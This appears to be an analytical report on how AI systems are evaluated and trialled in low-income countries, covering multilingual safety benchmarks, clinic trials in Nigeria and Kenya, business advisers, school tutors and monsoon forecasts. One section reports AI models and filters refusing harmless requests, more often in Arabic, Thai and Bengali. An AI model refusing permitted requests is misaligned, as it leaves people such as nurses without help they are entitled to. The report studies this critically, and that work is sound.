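Translating an English safety test into Hausa can show whether a model refuses the same requests in both languages, but not whether the test covers what people in northern Nigeria need protection from. An American test may include racial abuse but omit caste, or an ethnic nickname that sounds innocent to outsiders and has preceded violence. It may cover false claims about postal voting but not a rumour that people from one district need an extra document to vote. Its medical questions may leave out a local herbal remedy that is dangerous when taken with malaria drugs.

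Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety, and found that many apply Western categories of harm with little change. One dataset replaced the US Social Security number in its requests with Aadhaar, India's identity number, but kept the original categories. A benchmark for Indonesia added seven local categories that the widely used international lists lack, including regional separatism, supernatural beliefs and distortions of the national philosophy, Pancasila. AfriHate, a dataset of about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, records hate speech tied to regional politics. In a Singaporean exercise that the Frontier Model Forum describes, more than 350 people from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages.

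Local tests can give much worse results than general ones. ChatGPT failed on 53% of requests in FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark that includes Chinese philosophical values, but only 1.6% and 3.1% of those in two simpler Chinese benchmarks. FLAMES also uses more adversarial requests, so the difference does not measure how much harder the cultural content was.

Mustafa and Wu scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine qualities. The 27 safety benchmarks averaged 1.44 for reporting results by language, but only 0.81 for local categories of harm and 0.44 for dialects and mixed-language speech. Eighteen made no real allowance for dialects or mixing, although millions of people switch between Hindi and English within a sentence. On the Indonesian benchmark, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe replies considerably more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese and other local languages.

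Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks in the review focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten ability benchmarks. Researchers can evidently write good local questions, but they have done so more often to test ability than safety. The effort required is one obstacle, since AfriHate needed more than 20 institutions.

The scores involve a fair amount of judgement. When a second reviewer marked 12 of the benchmarks, the two reviewers gave identical scores in 51% of cases and scores within one point of each other in 92%. They agreed most on local categories of harm, and their agreement on dialects was among the lowest, so the shortage of local categories is a firmer result than the one on dialects. The review also draws mostly on English-language publications and may have missed regional work.

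### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused every request would pass any test that counts only refusals. But unnecessary refusals can also cause harm, for example when a nurse asks about safe doses of a strong painkiller. Such refusals may be more common in unfamiliar languages, but Mustafa and Wu found that only five of the 27 safety benchmarks measure them systematically.

On one of those benchmarks, Claude gave fewer harmful replies in Arabic and Thai than in English but was also more likely to refuse harmless requests. A test of harmful requests alone would have made Claude look better in Arabic and Thai. Another benchmark tested filters that block text with unusual patterns, on the assumption that attacks contain such patterns. The filters blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali and 97.9% of harmless questions that mixed languages, because they also classified ordinary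 Bengali as unusual.

According to *Section 8*, Claude Mythos Preview refused only 0.06% of harmless requests, but the rate in any one language could be higher than this average. If 2% of the test requests were in Hindi and the model refused 3% of those and no others, the overall rate would still be 0.06%. A useful report would show how often the model refuses harmless requests and complies with harmful ones in each language, using harmless questions that local people really ask.

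### Weapons and cyberattacks

Tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack are even more concentrated in English. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks, gives two main reasons to test in more languages. Attackers don't all work in English, and some technical knowledge is easier to find in other languages, so an English test could understate what a model can do.

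The brief cites Zhang and colleagues as evidence that safety can get worse outside English. Their results support this for some models, but in more than a third of the configurations safety was better outside English. This is a reason to test for both outcomes rather than assume English is always safest. The Forum also says it is unclear whether failures in other languages come from the model or from the separate filters companies place around it. It recommends testing the two separately, because retraining a model won't fix a filter that can't process Tamil.

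For these dangers, refusal rates matter less than uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model over other sources. Suppose people working in English complete 50% of a harmless stand-in task using web searches and 60% with a model. People working in a language with little online material complete 20% with searches and 45% with the same model. The model performs worse in the second language but gives more uplift, 25 percentage points rather than 10. The Forum therefore calls for separate baselines in each language. A realistic baseline should also let people use English sources and translation software, as a determined attacker would, which would probably narrow the difference.

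The same reply can be more dangerous in some countries than in others because local conditions differ. The Forum gives the example that in a country with weak controls on biological materials, information that poses little risk elsewhere could really help an attacker. An assessment that a model is safe enough in the United States may rely partly on American suppliers checking their customers.

No developer can run such tests in 7,000 languages. The Forum suggests thorough testing in a group of priority languages, basic testing in others and a minimum safety standard for low-resource ones. It suggests broader coverage for attempts to defeat safeguards, because an attacker can pick any language. Finding testers will be hard even for the priority languages, because each test needs people who are fluent in the language and expert in the weapon or type of attack. Every added translator also sees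 material that the developer is trying to keep secret.

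## Trials in clinics in Nigeria and Kenya

Ability and safety tests assess what a model writes. In a clinic, its advice also has to change what a health worker does in a way that helps the patient. According to the World Bank, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Kano, in northern Nigeria, and from Nairobi.

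### Two care plans for each patient

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested a language model's advice at two private clinics in Kano. It went to community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and are often the main providers of care in understaffed public clinics. Each patient's visit had six steps:

1. The health worker examined the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions.
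2. The clinic's software sent the plan to the model, which returned comments.
3. The health worker revised the plan or left it alone.
4. A physician examined the same patient independently and decided the actual treatment.
5. Research staff offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.
6. That evening or the next day, the physician graded both versions of the health worker's plan, without being told which one the model had influenced.

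The study ran from January to May 2025 with 660 patients, 21 health workers and eight physicians. In the first weeks, physicians always saw the unassisted plan first because of a software fault, and they tended to judge the first plan they read more harshly. The researchers therefore used physicians' grades only for the 491 patients who came after they fixed the fault, and most of those results cover 450 of these patients.

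After 95% of visits, the health workers reported that the advice had helped them provide better care. They changed their tests for 33% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their prescriptions for 54%.

The physicians saw little improvement. They found an error in about 64% of the unassisted plans, and the model's comments lowered that share by 0.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2, so a large improvement is unlikely. Plans with a missing medicine fell from 38.3% to 35.8%, and plans with missing care instructions from 41.1% to 38.9%. The comments had no detectable effect on diagnoses. The number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. They judged the assisted and unassisted plans equally harmful for 51% of patients, and their preferences were almost evenly split for the rest.

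Before seeing the results of *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) named four main outcomes in their analysis plan: any error, a severe error, which care plan was better, and whether treatment matched the laboratory results. Only the change in severe errors, a fall of about one percentage point, came close to statistical significance. The model may therefore have prevented a few serious mistakes while making little difference to most patients.

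Much of the model's advice would have made health workers' plans worse, at least by the physicians' standards. The model made 3.8 suggestions per patient, which the researchers had GPT-5 compare with the physician's plan. Of these suggestions, 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions. Of those, 58% brought the plan closer, only slightly more than if they had picked at random.

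Poor notes explain part of the problem. Abaluck and colleagues replaced the health workers' descriptions of symptoms with the physicians' and had the model generate its comments again. Its advice on laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's.

Everyone who revised a plan also got a second look at it, so even the small improvements may not all come from the model. Health workers also knew that nobody would carry out their plans, which may have changed how careful they were.

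### What the laboratory tests showed

Laboratory results don't depend on a physician's opinion. The table counts the tests that health workers and physicians planned for patients who turned out not to have the condition. Patients without relevant symptoms count as negative unless a physician's test showed otherwise.

| Condition | Patients | Positive cases | Negative tests, unassisted plan | Negative tests, assisted plan | Negative tests, physician's plan |
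|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 575 | 15 | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| Urinary tract infection | 354 | 15 | 25 | 38 | 11 |
| Anaemia | 449 | 49 | 37 | 60 | 16 |

After reading the model's comments, health workers ordered 22 fewer malaria tests that came back negative but 36 more for the other two conditions, a net increase of 14. The extra tests found one more urinary infection and one more case of anaemia. One malaria case went undetected because a health worker misunderstood the model's advice to make sure the test was positive before treating, and removed the test but kept the drug.

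The paper's text gives 32.7% as the share of patients who had a negative malaria test in the unassisted plan, but its table gives 52.2%, which matches 300 out of 575. A 2025 presentation of the results by Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues also gives the lower figure, but there it covers only negative tests that the physician had not ordered either.

The urine test costs about 50 cents, so finding one more infection among 15 extra tests could be worth the money even if the rest are negative. But better testing should also lead to better treatment, and the researchers found no significant change in treatment. Health workers gave the wrong treatment, or wrongly gave none, in about 7% of cases both with and without the model.

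The laboratory results also show a limit of using physicians as the standard. Of the 49 patients with anaemia, the physicians ordered a test for only four, the same number as the health workers did without help. Suggesting a test for any of the other 45 would have been correct but would have counted as moving away from the physician's plan.

### Readers who never met the patients

Three academic physicians in Kano with four years of postgraduate training also compared the plans. Two of them read the notes for each of 59 patients, along with the on-site physician's notes and the test results. The researchers chose these patients because the on-site physician rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or saw a large difference between the two plans. The error rates therefore don't apply to all 660 patients, but both groups of physicians judged the same plans.

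| Effect of the model's comments, in percentage points | Academic physicians | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Plans with short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Plans with a risk of long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |
| Plan judged the less harmful of the two | +25.4 | −7.1 |

All the academic physicians' results in the table are statistically significant, and none of the on-site physicians' are. The two groups' estimates for long-term harm are fairly close, and the on-site estimate differs mainly in being less precise. The groups differ much more on which plan was better overall.

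A manual review traced most of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to do more about it, and the academic physicians gave much more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. The academic physicians may have been right, because they had more training and untreated high blood pressure can kill people years later. But the on-site physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep taking the pills. The study can't show which group was right, because nobody followed the patients for years.

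The instructions to the model, in line with the on-site physicians' view, described high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient had signs of severe heart disease. Yet the sample reply in the paper's appendix begins with advice for the health worker to recheck a patient's blood pressure and treat it if it stays high.

### Why this matters for medical benchmarks

Most medical benchmarks resemble the academic physicians' task. They give a model a written case or question and grade its written answer. Someone who sees only the notes can judge whether a plan fits them, but can't tell whether the health worker missed a fact or recorded it wrongly.

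If a note records a high blood pressure reading that the plan doesn't address, a reader will mark this as an error and give credit to a model that adds a drug. But a physician who measured the pressure again after the patient had rested and found it normal would consider the drug unnecessary.

A simple formula shows what a written test leaves out:

patients helped = *r* × *m* × *f*

Here *r* is the share of patients whose notes contain the decisive fact, *m* is the share of those patients for whom the model gives the right advice, and *f* is the share of that advice that the health worker follows. If *r* is 60% and *f* is 50%, a model with an *m* of 70% helps 21% of patients, and one with an *m* of 95% helps 28.5%. A benchmark supplies the facts and grades only the answer, so it would show a gain of 25 percentage points when the share of patients helped rises by 7.5 points.

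Other studies of health workers have assessed written answers and found large benefits. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries*, Moosa, Malumi and colleagues had 36 Nigerian doctors, nurses and community health workers answer health questions with and without ChatGPT. Clinicians and patients rated the assisted answers as more accurate, complete, empathetic and trustworthy. This is useful evidence that ChatGPT can improve health workers' explanations, but the sample is small and the study did not measure outcomes for anyone who received the answers.

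*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* reports that models gave community health workers better answers than local experts did, even in a language other than English. It warns that a single question and answer is simpler than daily practice, and that health workers may not follow good advice.

Grades based on written notes don't always favour AI. When Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the harm from both plans, its ratings showed no significant improvement either, although it classed nearly all the plans as harmful. The Kano results therefore show only that readers and people who know the patient can disagree considerably, not that every reader will overrate assisted notes.

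The study also can't show that this gap is unique to poor countries, because it has no comparison group in a rich one. Doctors there might disagree with readers of their notes just as often.

### Whether the model had learned rich-country habits

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* cites a Nigerian clinic tool as an example of AI that doesn't fit local conditions, stating that it ordered far too many tests because it had learned the norms of rich countries. The likely source is an earlier study from the same research group, *An LLM's Medical Testing Recommendations in a Nigerian Clinic* (McPeak, Sautmann and colleagues, 2024). Anja Sautmann worked on both Nigerian studies and is listed as an author of the report in its reproducibility package (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026*).

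The later trial gives the claim only limited support. The model increased testing for anaemia and urinary infection but reduced it for malaria, and negative tests rose by about 4% overall. Before they saw any advice, health workers were ordering more than twice as many malaria tests as physicians, so AI did not create the habit of testing too much.

But this result doesn't refute the earlier finding, because Sautmann and colleagues had told the model to avoid excessive testing, citing the 2024 study as a reason. In the final instructions, they told it to recommend only critical tests and listed the tests the clinic could do.

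Those instructions may also explain the pattern better than rich-country habits. They told the model to recommend a malaria test only if nothing else explained a fever, and to recommend an anaemia test for long-lasting tiredness or dizziness. Malaria testing fell and anaemia testing rose. Researchers could test the World Bank's explanation by giving a model the same cases without local instructions, labelled as coming from Kano or from Ohio, and comparing its advice with what doctors in each place would do.

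The World Bank gives clearer examples of AI that fits local conditions poorly. A model for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients, trained on British hospital records, performed much worse on data from two hospitals in Viet Nam, where patients and disease patterns were different. In Thai clinics, a Google tool that looks for diabetic eye disease rejected more than 20% of nurses' photographs because of the lighting. Retraining on local data might help with the Vietnamese patients, while better lighting may have been enough for the Thai clinics.

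### Penda Health's first study

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Penda used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build a tool for these officers called AI Consult (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

Penda spent a lot of time on when and how the tool should interrupt. In an early version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the model when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

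The version in the study checks the notes in the background whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as symptoms or diagnosis. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician can ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing. Early tests produced too many red alerts about missing medical history, so Penda made the rules more lenient. It also chose GPT-4o partly for speed, so that advice would arrive before the clinician made a decision.

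Staff from Penda and OpenAI carried out the study. It covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics, with about half the clinicians using AI Consult. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Per 100 visits, about 5.5 fewer had a diagnostic error and about 7.2 fewer had a treatment error.

Patients reported a much smaller difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The error rates, like the academic physicians' grades in Kano, are based on clinicians' notes. The tool reminds clinicians to record missing details, which makes the notes look better even if the clinician had already asked the patient about them. GPT-4.1 also graded the notes and found reductions of 19% in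 diagnostic errors and 22% in treatment errors, both larger than the physicians found.

The effect grew once Penda, after an initial period, began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Korom and colleagues regard this encouragement, the interface and a capable model as all essential. That is plausible, but the study didn't vary them separately. Clinicians were also gaining experience, and Penda was still improving the software during the initial period, so it's unclear from the study how much of the gain came from the encouragement.

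Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. Over the study, the share of visits in which the tool initially gave a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group.

### The randomised trial in Nairobi

A later trial put more weight on patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

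The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures without knowing which group a patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% *lower* with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher.

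The direction probably changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At Kawangware, for example, 329 patients were in the AI group and 24 were in the group without AI. Suppose one clinic has a failure rate of 4% without AI and 3% with it, and a second has rates of 1% without it and 0.8% with it. If 80% of the AI patients attend the first clinic and 80% of the non-AI patients attend the second, the overall failure rate is 2.6% with AI and 1.6% without, even though the rate is lower with AI at both clinics.

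The adjusted estimate corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A reduction of five would be about a quarter of all failures, so the trial does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. The model cost about four cents per patient to run, or $8 for each failure avoided if the estimate is right, not counting software, staff and training.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller effect. Six patients died and 27 were admitted to hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. Because such events were rare, comparing them reliably would have required more than 100,000 patients.

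The tool may matter most in such rare cases. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. One case can't show how often this happens, and it would barely change an average over thousands of visits for coughs and fevers.

As in Kano, reviewers preferred the assisted notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating with AI were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. But the trial found no significant difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure. The Kano reviewers had credited the model with better care for high blood pressure, but in Nairobi 4.7% of adults in the AI group were newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, compared with 5.5% in the other group.

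Clinicians' responses to the alerts may have limited the benefit. Reviewers checked 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The reviewers considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 72% of cases.

The comparison group was also unusually strong. Penda already audited its clinicians, and an earlier system of fixed rules had raised compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably kept good habits from using earlier versions of AI Consult. The tool might therefore help more at a weaker clinic, but only if that clinic has electronic records, a reliable connection and someone to maintain the system. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that their results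 may not apply to rural or public clinics.

### What carries over to newer models

The four studies differ in what they compared and who judged the result.

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Evidence on patients | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abaluck and colleagues | 660 patients | The same health worker's plan before and after advice | Laboratory tests and physicians who examined them | GPT-4 |
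| Korom and colleagues | 39,849 visits | Clinicians with and without the tool | Follow-up calls | GPT-4o |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 9,691 patients | Clinicians randomly assigned to the tool or not | Treatment failure within 14 days | GPT-4o |
| Moosa and colleagues | 36 health workers | Answers with and without help | None | ChatGPT |

The Kano paper doesn't name its model, but *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) identifies it as GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024, so both are several generations old. OpenAI reports that scores on HealthBench, its test of health conversations, doubled between GPT-4o and o3, which was released in 2025. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for a particular time rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do.

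The figures for the quality of advice are therefore the least likely to hold for newer models. A newer model might make fewer suggestions that a physician would reject and fewer unsafe red alerts. It might also prompt for a missing symptom instead of working from incomplete notes, which would raise both *r* and *m* in the formula. Neither the lack of improvement in Kano nor the 4% of unsafe or inappropriate alerts in Nairobi is good evidence about the models of late 2026.

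The measurement problems will last longer. Even with a better model, someone reading the notes can't see a patient who has gone home, and a 2% failure rate is no easier to study. A better model could even widen the gap between notes and care by writing more convincing notes. The obstacles in the clinic may also remain, since a clinician who ignores a correct warning from GPT-4o may ignore the same warning from its successor.

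Researchers can update part of the evidence without another trial. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release anonymised notes, the model's replies, patients' outcomes and the expert ratings of 2,000 visits. Researchers could then run a newer model on the same notes to see whether its advice is better and whether it flags the patients whose treatment later failed. They would still need a new trial to find out whether clinicians would act on that advice and whether their patients would recover more often.

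## Trials with small firms, pupils and farmers

Clinicians in the Nairobi trial were already well supported, which left AI less to improve. Most shopkeepers, pupils and farmers in poor countries have no such support, so an AI adviser or tutor might help them more. The least skilled workers gained most in early workplace experiments, which gave another reason to expect this.

### The early workplace experiments

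Noy and Zhang had people do professional writing tasks online with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT finished faster, and less skilled writers accounted for most of the improvement. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, found a similar pattern among 5,172 customer support agents at a large business software company. The company gradually introduced an assistant that followed each chat and suggested replies. With it, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

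Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. Some of the gain remained when the software broke down, which suggests that agents had learned from its recommendations.

Some of the agents Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied worked in a poorer country. Marsheck's *AI for social good* places the agents in the Philippines and the United States. It is a review for J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials on poverty. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the assistant improved English fluency, particularly among international agents. A later randomised trial at the Chinese company Alibaba covered 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year in the job. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that the assistant there improved agents' interactions with customers but did not help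 them resolve more problems, and that it had drawbacks for the top agents.

### A business adviser in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, tested whether AI could help people run a business, which is a less well defined task than answering a customer's question. The researchers randomly assigned 322 Kenyan business owners to receive access to a GPT-4 adviser they could message on WhatsApp. Another 318 owners received links to training guides from the International Labour Organization, which the researchers chose because they expected the guides to have little effect.

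The team spent months adapting the adviser's instructions, with help from Kenyan entrepreneurs. The adviser had to ask about the business, offer three to five practical suggestions and avoid expensive or high-tech solutions. The researchers surveyed owners about revenue and profit three times before introducing the adviser and four times afterwards.

On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses started below the median did nearly 10% worse with it, while those above the median did over 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain. After a correction for multiple tests, the p-value is 0.02 for the lower group and 0.09 for the higher group, and the published version says only that high performers "may have benefited".

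The owners were not typical of informal workers. The researchers recruited them through advertisements on Meta's platforms and kept only those who completed three surveys. Their average age was 26, and 53% had completed college. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that 80% had never used ChatGPT or similar tools, but the study's appendix reports that 36% used ChatGPT at least once a week. If the appendix is right, many owners in the comparison group could already get AI advice, and the trial may understate the AI adviser's effect.

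### Why the weaker owners did worse

In a December 2023 version of the paper, Otis and colleagues concluded that weaker owners did worse because they asked about much harder problems. They dropped this explanation from the published version, where they report no important difference in the questions or the advice. Weaker and stronger owners both asked about finding customers, managing money and keeping livestock, for example, and the median owner in each group received 15 suggestions.

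According to the published explanation, the two groups acted on different suggestions. When describing changes to their business, weaker owners with the adviser were 12 percentage points more likely to mention discounts or advertising than those in the control group, where 41% did. Stronger owners showed no significant increase, and their changes tended to be more specific. One cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

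An invented example shows how the same advice could help one owner and hurt another.

| Suggestion | Effect on profit | Chance that a weaker owner picks it | Chance that a stronger owner picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut prices | −15% | 60% | 10% |
| Buy advertising | −5% | 30% | 10% |
| Add a product that local customers want | +20% | 10% | 80% |

The three suggestions have an average effect of zero. The weaker owner can expect profit to fall by 8.5% (−9 − 1.5 + 2), and the stronger one can expect it to rise by 14% (−1.5 − 0.5 + 16). A call centre agent faces less risk if nearly all the suggested replies are usable, because even a poor choice does little damage.

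This explanation fits the data, but Otis and colleagues didn't randomise which advice people followed. Weaker owners may also have had less money. An owner with no savings can cut prices but can't buy a games console, however well she judges the advice. If lack of money limited their choices, a small loan might help them more than a better adviser.

The results in Kenya and in the call centres point in opposite directions. The type of task seems a more likely reason than the country, since some of the call centre agents were in the Philippines. To test this, researchers would need to offer the same adviser to small businesses in a rich country, where struggling owners might also cut their prices too far.

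More tailored support may reduce the problem. In a trial Marsheck describes, an AI tool chose training materials for new sellers on a Chinese shopping site based on each seller's sales data. These sellers earned more revenue than those not offered training. David Holtz, one of the researchers on the Kenyan trial, said in an interview with Columbia Business School that human coaches might help owners use the advice. Once built, the AI adviser costs only a few dollars per participant, so coaching would probably become the main expense.

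The closest follow-up trials have not yet reported results. In *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, Anderson (2026) registered a trial of a customised model designed to help entrepreneurs understand their customers and find new ones. Access to the model runs until November 2026. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026) is a registered trial of spoken training and generative AI in Tanzania. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, describes a similar trial of a Swahili voice chatbot for small businesses, with results due in 2027. Spoken advice could reach owners who struggle to read, but it won't by itself help them choose between suggestions.

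### Maths and English tutors in West Africa

Trials with pupils have had better results on average. The table gives the effects in standard deviations (SD) of pupils' scores. A gain of 0.25 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

| Country | Tool | How pupils used it | Comparison group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Rori | Two half-hour maths sessions a week | Regular maths lessons, no Rori | 0.37 SD |
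| Nigeria | Microsoft Copilot | After-school English sessions for six weeks | No after-school sessions | 0.23 SD in English |
| Sierra Leone | Google Gemini | Half of maths lessons for eight weeks | Standard maths lessons | 0.26 SD |

Rori is a chat-based maths tutor that pupils use on a phone. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024) reports a trial with about 1,000 pupils at 11 schools run by Rising Academies. The researchers randomly chose five schools to use Rori during study periods and six to continue without it. Pupils worked on their own, with a teacher in the room to fix technical problems. The paper describes the tool as low-cost, and schools need little beyond phones and a connection to use it.

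The comparison has two weaknesses. Pupils used Rori in addition to normal maths lessons, so part of the gain may come from an extra hour of practice a week. The researchers randomised schools rather than pupils, and with only 11 schools, one unusually good teacher or head could noticeably change the result.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Microsoft Copilot, then running on GPT-4, with Nigerian pupils in their first year of senior secondary school. The overall effect was 0.31 SD on a test that covered digital skills and knowledge of AI as well as English. Pupils would probably pick up those first two just by using a chatbot, so the 0.23 SD effect for English is a better measure of tutoring. De Simone and colleagues rank the programme among the most cost-effective ways to improve learning, but that ranking may not hold for a school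 that must first buy computers.

San Martin and Sajid (2025) checked the Nigerian study for the World Bank and reproduced every table and figure. Their check makes a calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't show what caused the gain. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, describe the Nigerian sessions as teacher-guided, so pupils got extra English sessions, a teacher and the Copilot chatbot together. A third group with the same sessions and teachers but no Copilot would have shown how much the chatbot contributed.

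The trial in Sierra Leone avoids part of this problem, because lessons with Gemini replaced ordinary lessons instead of adding to them. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms at 12 government-supported schools. Teachers in both groups had the same training. In the Gemini classrooms, teachers introduced each topic, had pupils work in pairs on a shared device, then led a discussion. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on test scores runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, so the true effect could be very small or substantial. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests.

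Pupils who were already good at maths gained more. The effect rose by about 0.2 standard deviations (SD) for each SD increase in a pupil's starting score. If that relationship is linear, a pupil who started one SD below average gained only about 0.06 SD. Pupils with better previous results also benefited more in Nigeria, although weaker pupils improved too. Google and Fab AI suspect that low motivation and weak reading and digital skills held some pupils back. A tutor can therefore raise average scores in a poor country while the pupils who most need help fall further behind their classmates.

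### Monsoon forecasts in Telangana

Weather forecasts differ from other tools because they predict something specific, and a farmer doesn't have to ask questions or choose from a list of suggestions. In the southern Indian state of Telangana, the monsoon brings 80% of the year's rain and the average farm is about one hectare, according to *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Farmers must make many of their decisions about land and seed before they know when the rain will start.

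Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *The value of forecasts*, randomly assigned 250 villages to receive a forecast of when the monsoon would begin, an offer of insurance, or neither. The forecast changed farmers' expectations and then their decisions. Those who learned the rains would come later than they had thought planted less land, and those who got good news spent more on inputs such as seed and fertiliser. Farmers also changed their crops and their businesses outside farming.

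The trial is good evidence for forecasts but only indirect evidence for AI. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute in Germany, and J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India* attributes it to recent advances in weather modelling without mentioning AI. AI-driven forecasts later reached far more people, with about 38 million farmers in 13 Indian states receiving monsoon forecasts by text message in 2025, according to Precision Development, a non-profit that provides information to farmers. If these forecasts were as accurate and arrived as early, farmers would probably respond in much the same way. The organisation and its partners randomised part of the roll-out in the state of Odisha, which should provide a more direct test.

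The Potsdam forecast arrives about 40 days before the monsoon, and tests on 50 years of past weather suggest that it is right about 73% of the time. That is far from perfect, but its value depends on what a farmer would otherwise know. Suppose early and late monsoons are equally likely, and a farmer can plant one of two crops:

| Crop | Profit if the monsoon is early | Profit if it is late |
|---|---|---|
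| Thirsty crop | 100 | 0 |
| Hardy crop | 60 | 50 |

Without a forecast, the hardy crop is the better choice, with an average profit of 55. If a forecast is right 73% of the time and a farmer trusts it, she plants the thirsty crop when it predicts early rain and earns 73 on average (0.73 × 100). When it predicts late rain, she plants the hardy crop and earns 52.7 on average (0.73 × 50 + 0.27 × 60). Her average across both predictions is about 62.9, or 7.9 more than without the forecast.

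A farmer who already has a forecast that is right 70% of the time earns 61.5 by the same calculation, so the new forecast is worth only 1.4 to him. It is equally accurate for both farmers, but it is worth more than five times as much to the one who had no forecast before.

### The model, the local adaptation or the alternative

A trial measures the difference between what people achieve with AI and what they achieve with the alternative, so a weaker tool can have a larger effect where the alternative is worse. Suppose a pupil with a good human tutor masters 11 maths topics in a term, while a pupil whose school has no qualified maths teacher masters 4. An excellent AI tutor that helps pupils master 12 would add one topic for the first pupil, while a mediocre one that helps them master 8 would add four for the second.

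*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial of LearnLM, Google's tutoring model. LearnLM taught teenagers under a human tutor's supervision, and the trial compared its lessons with those of expert human tutors working alone, which is a demanding comparison. Another group received written hints designed to correct common mistakes. Schools in rural Sierra Leone rarely have expert tutors to spare, so a ministry there that saw only a small gain over human tutors in Britain could wrongly conclude that AI would do little for its own pupils.

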